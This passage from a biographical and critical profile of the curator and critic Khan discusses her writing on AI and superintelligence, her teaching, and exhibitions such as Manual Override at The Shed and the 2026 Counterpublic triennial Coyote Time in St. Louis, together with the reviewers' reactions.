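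Khan then returned to the first essay, *Towards a Poetics Of Artificial Superintelligence*. She says in a note in the 2020 version that she had originally made no room for the politics of speculation. "Speculation is a political act," she writes. She now reads Bostrom's book as well-researched science fiction, and complains that his philosophy often ends in support for global surveillance. She adds that people need metaphors to build the relationships they hope to have with technology.

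Yet the hurricane entry is almost unchanged, so the revised essay contains both positions. A reader convinced by the new note has good reason to reject the hurricane entry.

Her later position was not entirely new, since it is close to what she says she learned from writing about companies, mostly before 2015. The superintelligence essay looks more like an exception than a starting point, perhaps because superintelligence didn't exist and so there was no manufacturer for her to investigate.

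### Recent talks and reviews

Khan recommends three interviews on her website: "What Kind of Eye is This?", from Yale's Center for Collaborative Arts and Media, the *Flash Art* conversation with Bellini, and an episode of the podcast *Urgent Futures*. The Yale title repeats a question she asks under the green lights in Detroit. She was still searching for metaphors on the podcast, where, according to its host, Jesse Damiani, they discussed how the available words shape what people notice about technology, and how critics can diagnose AI's limits without losing sight of what it might become.

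On 13 November 2025 she gave a lecture called "On Discernment" at Stanford University, eight days after a related talk announced in UC Santa Cruz's *Discernment* (2025). The abstract in Stanford University's *Christensen Distinguished Lecture* starts from W.J.T. Mitchell's book *What Do Pictures Want?* and asks what AI-generated images want from the people who look at them. These wants presumably belong to people, since the abstract also mentions the "many hands beyond the frame" that design such images, although the question sounds like the anthropomorphism she attacked in 2015. Read this way, the question is close to the one about whose interest a name serves.

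Her review of Lawrence Lek's exhibition *NOX High-Rise*, in New York Review of Architecture's *Cars, They're Just Like Us!* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the early essay. Lek imagines a clinic for self-driving cars that have started to feel and to question their work. One of them, Enigma-76, wonders if anyone is watching it, broods on its ancestry and follows a horse into the desert for therapy. In 2015 Khan had called human-like cyborgs absurd and dangerously inept as preparation for superintelligence, but in 2025 she was moved by a worried car and identified with it.

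She is reviewing fiction, and she is careful to write of a "simulation" or "impression" of consciousness. But she also says that human minds are computational, like machines, and prone to look for patterns. In a 2019 book she insisted that machine seeing is nothing like human seeing, but later in the book she compared the way people learn to a form of machine learning. She seems never to have settled how alike the two are. Her advice about labels doesn't depend on the answer, but her case against anthropomorphism is weaker if human and machine minds are similar, since human comparisons would then mislead less.

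### *AI Art and the Stakes for Art Criticism*

Khan's website still called her next book forthcoming in August 2026. Two biographies from her 2025 appearances had given 2025 as its publication year, and a bookseller later listed it for 1 May 2026. Khan lists it under 2026, in Lund Humphries' series New Horizons in Contemporary Art.

According to the publisher's description, the new book will offer ways to judge AI-generated images beyond calling them dreams or hallucinations. Khan had already rejected the idea that networks dream in her earlier *Seeing, Naming, Knowing*. The description says the new book will treat AI images as distorted mirrors of people's visual culture, and will be neither hostile to the technology nor uncritical of it.

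An earlier description in Good Reading, under the title *AI Art, Machine Learning and the Stakes for Art Criticism*, focused more on the "strange, uneasy partnerships" between technology companies, large art institutions and critics. Khan has first-hand experience of these partnerships. In 2019 The Brooklyn Rail introduced her as the editor of *Prototype*, a forthcoming book from Google's Artist and Machine Intelligence group.

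## What has she taught and curated?

Since 2018 Khan has taught at five universities and art schools, mostly in departments that train people to make things. As a curator she has mainly commissioned new work, which the host institution pays for and presents. She has often chosen artists she had already written about or worked with.

### Hunter College and Rhode Island School of Design

Khan designed "Hybrid Criticism in the Age of AI" for the film and media department of Hunter College, New York, in 2018. The course drew on literary criticism, game criticism and engineering, a mixture she thought would make writing about technology more accurate. According to Khan's CV, students learned to write about technology as something people make and fill with their ideology, and to use such criticism to suggest a more ethical way to design it. Earlier, as a graduate student at Iowa, she taught thirty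 undergraduates to build stories from surrealist images, with film, music and contemporary art as inspiration.

She bases the course on the argument that most people learn about computer systems through language she calls technocratic and designed, and that those who adopt it without question end up using the systems passively. A familiar example, though not one from her course description, is "the cloud", which makes a company's warehouse of computers sound like a natural phenomenon and can discourage people from asking who owns it.

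Khan goes further and says that only better criticism lets people deal with the ethical and social problems these systems raise. That is too strong, since in Detroit it took Robert Williams's lawsuit to change the rules on arrests. But the word "match" suggests more certainty than the software provides, and an officer who had learned to question it might have made a few more enquiries before arresting Williams.

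Khan joined the Digital + Media department at Rhode Island School of Design (RISD) the same year. Her first four courses covered the history of media art, critical writing, critical theory with artistic research, and writing for industrial designers. She taught critical writing to graduate students in art and design, according to a biography on the arts platform Digital Earth. The Hunter argument has a more practical use for design students, who may get to choose the words on a product before the public sees them.

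For the following year she planned "Criticism in the Age of AI", a graduate course she had conceived. Its title suggests it grew out of the Hunter course. She was also due to teach a graphic design studio with Paul Soulellis, who had been a guest in a talk series she ran at Eyebeam. No reading list or assignments from the two AI courses have turned up, so her own descriptions are the best guide to what students did.

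Her title at RISD was "Critic", a rank that some American art schools give to teachers, often part-time ones. Later biographies say "professor", probably because few people outside those schools would recognise the rank. While at RISD, she was nominated for the John R. Frazier Award for Excellence in Teaching.

### Los Angeles, Santa Cruz and Berlin

Khan was Arts Council Professor in the Design Media Arts department at UCLA from 2024 to 2025. She then taught history and theory at SCI-Arc, an architecture school in Los Angeles, and is now on the Creative Technologies faculty at UC Santa Cruz. In the lecture introduction on Khan's website, Ishan Pal Singh gave an audience at the University of Michigan's architecture school one reason for such a school to hire a critic of AI. He said architects like to think they author their tools but are more often authored by them.

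Khan and the researcher Maya Indira Ganesh also created and helped to run AI Anarchies, a week-long school of workshops and debate about the idea of an "anarchic AI" at the Akademie der Künste in Berlin. Its subtitle, "Experiments in Study, Collective Learning and Unlearning", suggests that the two organisers were as interested in how people study AI as in the technology. A group of fellows attended for all seven days. The speakers included the artists Hito Steyerl and Heba Amin, and Jackie Wang, whose visit to the Roswell museum opens Khan's superintelligence essay. Khan dates the week to 2021, but no independent confirmation of the year was found.

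### Trust and Believe

Khan's residency at Eyebeam led to *Trust and Believe*, a symposium she organised there in 2017. It brought together artists, poets, programmers and designers to look at AI as a matter of conversation and storytelling. The programme had short talks, performances, poetry readings and a demonstration of how to make a bot. She asked the audience to consider how talking to machines changes people, and how far people have engineered the machine's side of the conversation.

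How chatbots shape people was a good subject for a symposium in 2017, though it could have seemed premature when most chatbots were easy to confuse. Pairing the poems with the workshop was also sensible, because someone who has just watched another person write a bot's replies is less likely to think the bot means what it says.

### *Manual Override*

Khan's first large exhibition was *Manual Override* at The Shed, an arts centre in Manhattan. It ran from 13 November 2019 to 12 January 2020 (The Shed, 2019), so some biographies date it to 2019 and others to 2020. It had six works by five artists, including four new commissions. The Shed (2019) described Khan as its first guest curator. She had already spoken at one of The Shed's preview events in 2018, with Laurie Anderson and Tino Sehgal.

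In her curatorial statement for *Manual Override* at The Shed, Khan asks visitors to see technology as "our mirror, easily read" instead of as a threat or a saviour. She suggests that people are also coded, socially by culture and genetically by DNA. Once they understand how this works, they can predict how others will model them and find places to interrupt the process. The override of the title is therefore something people do together, through networks, which she contrasts with a lone hero pulling the lever.

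The word "code" covers too many different things here. A programmer can rewrite software in an afternoon, but customs may take a generation to change, and understanding your DNA doesn't let you edit it. "Easily read" is also hard to reconcile with *Seeing, Naming, Knowing*, from the same year, in which Khan accepts that companies won't open their systems to outsiders soon. Her point about acting together doesn't depend on either claim, and the way one of the artists worked supported it better.

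Lynn Hershman Leeson had spent decades making art with scientists, geneticists and engineers, and The Shed described this way of working as the basis of the whole exhibition. She showed the last episode of *The Electronic Diaries*, a video series she had begun in 1984, and a new installation, *Shadow Stalker*. Visitors typed in an email address and saw personal details that a search had found about them. The installation also dealt with predictive policing, so visitors could experience some of what Khan's book describes.

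Morehshin Allahyari, who had been a resident at Eyebeam alongside Khan, contributed a virtual-reality work named after Kabous, a jinn who brings nightmares. Sondra Perry, the subject of Khan's *Flash Art* essay, made a new video titled *you out here look n like you don't belong to nobody: heavy metal and reflective*. The other two artists were Simon Fujiwara and Martine Syms, and Khan had interviewed Syms twice.

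Aruna D'Souza reviewed the exhibition for the arts magazine 4Columns. *Manual Override* (D'Souza, 2019) opens with her childhood memory of hiding under a blanket at a drive-in to watch *Westworld*, the 1973 film in which theme-park robots catch a computer virus. The memory suits an exhibition about who is in control, though Khan wanted visitors to stop picturing runaway technology like those robots. Khan calls the review "beautiful" and also lists coverage in *Vogue*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

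On her website, she gives the attendance as 30,000 in two months, or roughly 500 people a day. No count from The Shed was found to confirm this. The ticket also admitted people to an Agnes Denes exhibition, so some of the 30,000 may have come mainly for that.

### *A Cosmic Movie Camera*

The Biennale de l'Image en Mouvement is an exhibition of film and video art at the Centre d'Art Contemporain Genève. Khan curated the 2024 edition, *A Cosmic Movie Camera*, with Andrea Bellini, who interviewed her in *Flash Art*. They first planned it for 2023, according to a biography from Independent Curators International. It ran from January to May 2024.

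Khan summarized the theme as the relation between cosmic perspectives and technological vision. This subject is much broader than a shop camera in Detroit, and vaguer, because a cosmic perspective belongs to no one. The choice of artists kept the theme closer to her usual subjects. Lawrence Lek, whose simulated buildings she had written about in 2015, made one of the fifteen new films. Lauren Lee McCarthy, Jenna Sutela and the collective Interspecifics made others.

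Khan says that critics reviewed the biennial widely and favourably, and that it drew more visitors than any earlier edition. She gives no attendance figure, and no count from the centre was found, so the attendance claim rests on her word. The one article she names is "A Camera Tracks to Infinity", a feature in *Mousse* by Alice Bucknell, who writes about art and makes video games. Khan later commissioned a game from Bucknell. The feature came first, so the commission doesn't discredit it, but a review by a critic less closely connected to Khan would be better evidence of how the exhibition was received.

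### *Coyote Time*

The largest exhibition Khan has worked on, *Coyote Time*, takes its title from Bucknell's game. It is the third edition of Counterpublic, a triennial of public art in St. Louis, and runs from 10 September to 12 December 2026. Khan is one of five curators, with Jordan Carter, Raphael Fonseca, Stefanie Hessler and Wanda Nanibush. The exhibition includes 50 artists, according to Killscreen's *Coyote Time closes with a Cherokee Street dance party* (2026).

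Coyote time is a rule in video games that lets a character jump for a few frames after running off a ledge, much as Wile E. Coyote hangs in the air before he drops. Re'al Christian explains in e-flux's *Counterpublic 2026, “Coyote Time”* that designers introduced it to stop players giving up in a rage.

The organisers have used the phrase a little differently. Kristin Fleischmann Brewer, Counterpublic's deputy director, described it in St. Louis Magazine's *Counterpublic prepares to transform St. Louis with “Coyote Time”* (2026) as the moment when you take a risk and jump, and might fall or find a platform. Her version is more cheerful, a leap of faith. Killscreen's *A whole triennial is named for a platformer's grace period* (2026) keeps closer to the game and describes the grace period as also being borrowed time, because the ground has already gone. This reading suits a city that is still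 recovering from a tornado in May 2025. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody sets the length of St. Louis's grace period the way a designer does in a game.

The game is a text adventure with deliberately coarse two-dimensional graphics, set over one long night in St. Louis when past and future versions of the city collide. Bucknell told the writer and artist Carney (2026), in *Coyote Time*, that the aim was to stretch the suspended moment across the whole game. After several years working on games with realistic graphics, Bucknell wanted to see what appears when that detail is lost. Carney felt nostalgia, anxiety and bliss while playing.

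Both Carney and Killscreen credit Khan with the commission. The work was an obvious choice for someone who began as a critic at *Kill Screen*, and the magazine was enthusiastic about a triennial named after a rule from platform games. The exhibition shows the work in two parts, one at Laclede's Landing on the riverfront and the other at the City Museum, where many players will be families visiting for the slides.

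Khan also lists commissions from Won Ju Lim, Alan Nakagawa, Inès Kivimäki, and Ryan Trecartin with Lizzie Fitch. Kivimäki worked with the International Institute of St. Louis, which helps recent immigrants settle. For *Third Space*, she studied its archives and made architectural models, which led to furniture for shared rooms such as the nursery and playroom.

### What the reviewers thought

Eileen G'Sell (2026) wrote enthusiastically about the triennial in *The Counterpublic Triennial Pollinates a Budding St. Louis*. She thought the best works brought the energy of the city's arts districts to empty and neglected places, and that the art made outsiders reconsider their prejudices about the region. She described retirees mixing with hipsters in a heatwave on the opening weekend. Any exhibition looks liveliest on its opening weekend, but visitors did go to parts of the city that art audiences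 usually miss.

Other reviewers asked what residents get from it. d'Avignon (2026) began *St Louis's Counterpublic triennial explores connections between art and civic infrastructure* with a warning from the artist Martha Rosler that property development can absorb artists' attempts to improve public life. She asked how much responsibility artists should have to take on when public services fail. The city was still waiting for more than $1 billion in federal housing grants after the tornado. She gives Kivimäki's furniture as one example of an artist being useful, because the institute already knew what the people it serves needed.

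Michael Allen, a writer who has moved away from St. Louis, made the most specific complaint, about Chouteau's Landing, a riverside industrial district where Counterpublic uses a warehouse in a developer's project. A fire wrecked much of a neighbouring factory complex in November 2025, and visitors can see the rubble from the entrance. Allen (2026), in *St. Louis in “Coyote Time”*, found that very little inside the building helps them make sense of it. He liked several of the works but thought the curators had arranged most of them for convenience, with no connection to the place.

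Allen says Hessler curated most of this section, so the criticism applies only partly to Khan, if at all. He exempts Lim's *Parasiting*, which Khan lists among her commissions, and calls it "incredibly detailed". He most admired Anika Todd's *Siren Song*, a cluster of municipal warning sirens that play sounds recorded in the Mississippi. The city's sirens had failed to warn people about the tornado. No source credits Khan with commissioning Todd.

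His objection is serious for an exhibition billed as public art. Moving good works into a damaged district gives people a reason to visit it, as G'Sell says, but they could look at most of these works just as well in a museum. *Third Space* avoids the problem in a modest way, because children at the institute can use the furniture whether or not anyone tells them it is art.

### Writing and making work with artists

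Khan has also made art, usually by writing the text. Her libretto "Space Between" is about the history of fibre optics and networked communication. She wrote it for an opera performance by the artist Spiros Hadjidjanos and Bill Kouligas, founder of the record label PAN. Pan Daijing sang it at *Decession*, an event at the Volksbühne theatre in Berlin.

The opera was performed in Berlin on 30 April 2016. Khan's website dates it to 2018, but her CV lists the 2016 date and links to a review that the music magazine *FACT* published four days after the performance. A second performance followed in Munich in 2017. Khan also created a virtual influencer with the studio Team Rolfes for the Unsound festival, and says she has ghostwritten many performance scripts.

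In 2018 Khan co-directed Process Park, a four-week residency in Pine Plains, New York, where she lived with the artists and led readings and critiques. The same year she made *A Wild Ass Beyond: ApocalypseRN* with Sondra Perry, Caitlin Cherry and American Artist (the last is one person's legal name). Performance Space New York commissioned the work, for which the four produced a tiny house, a garden, a film and a library.

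Two of her three collaborators later received commissions through her. Perry was in *Manual Override* the following year, and American Artist made a film for Geneva in 2024. Curators often hire people they have worked with, and the earlier collaboration was public, so both institutions must have known about it. Still, an unknown artist's best route into a Khan exhibition may be to work with her first.
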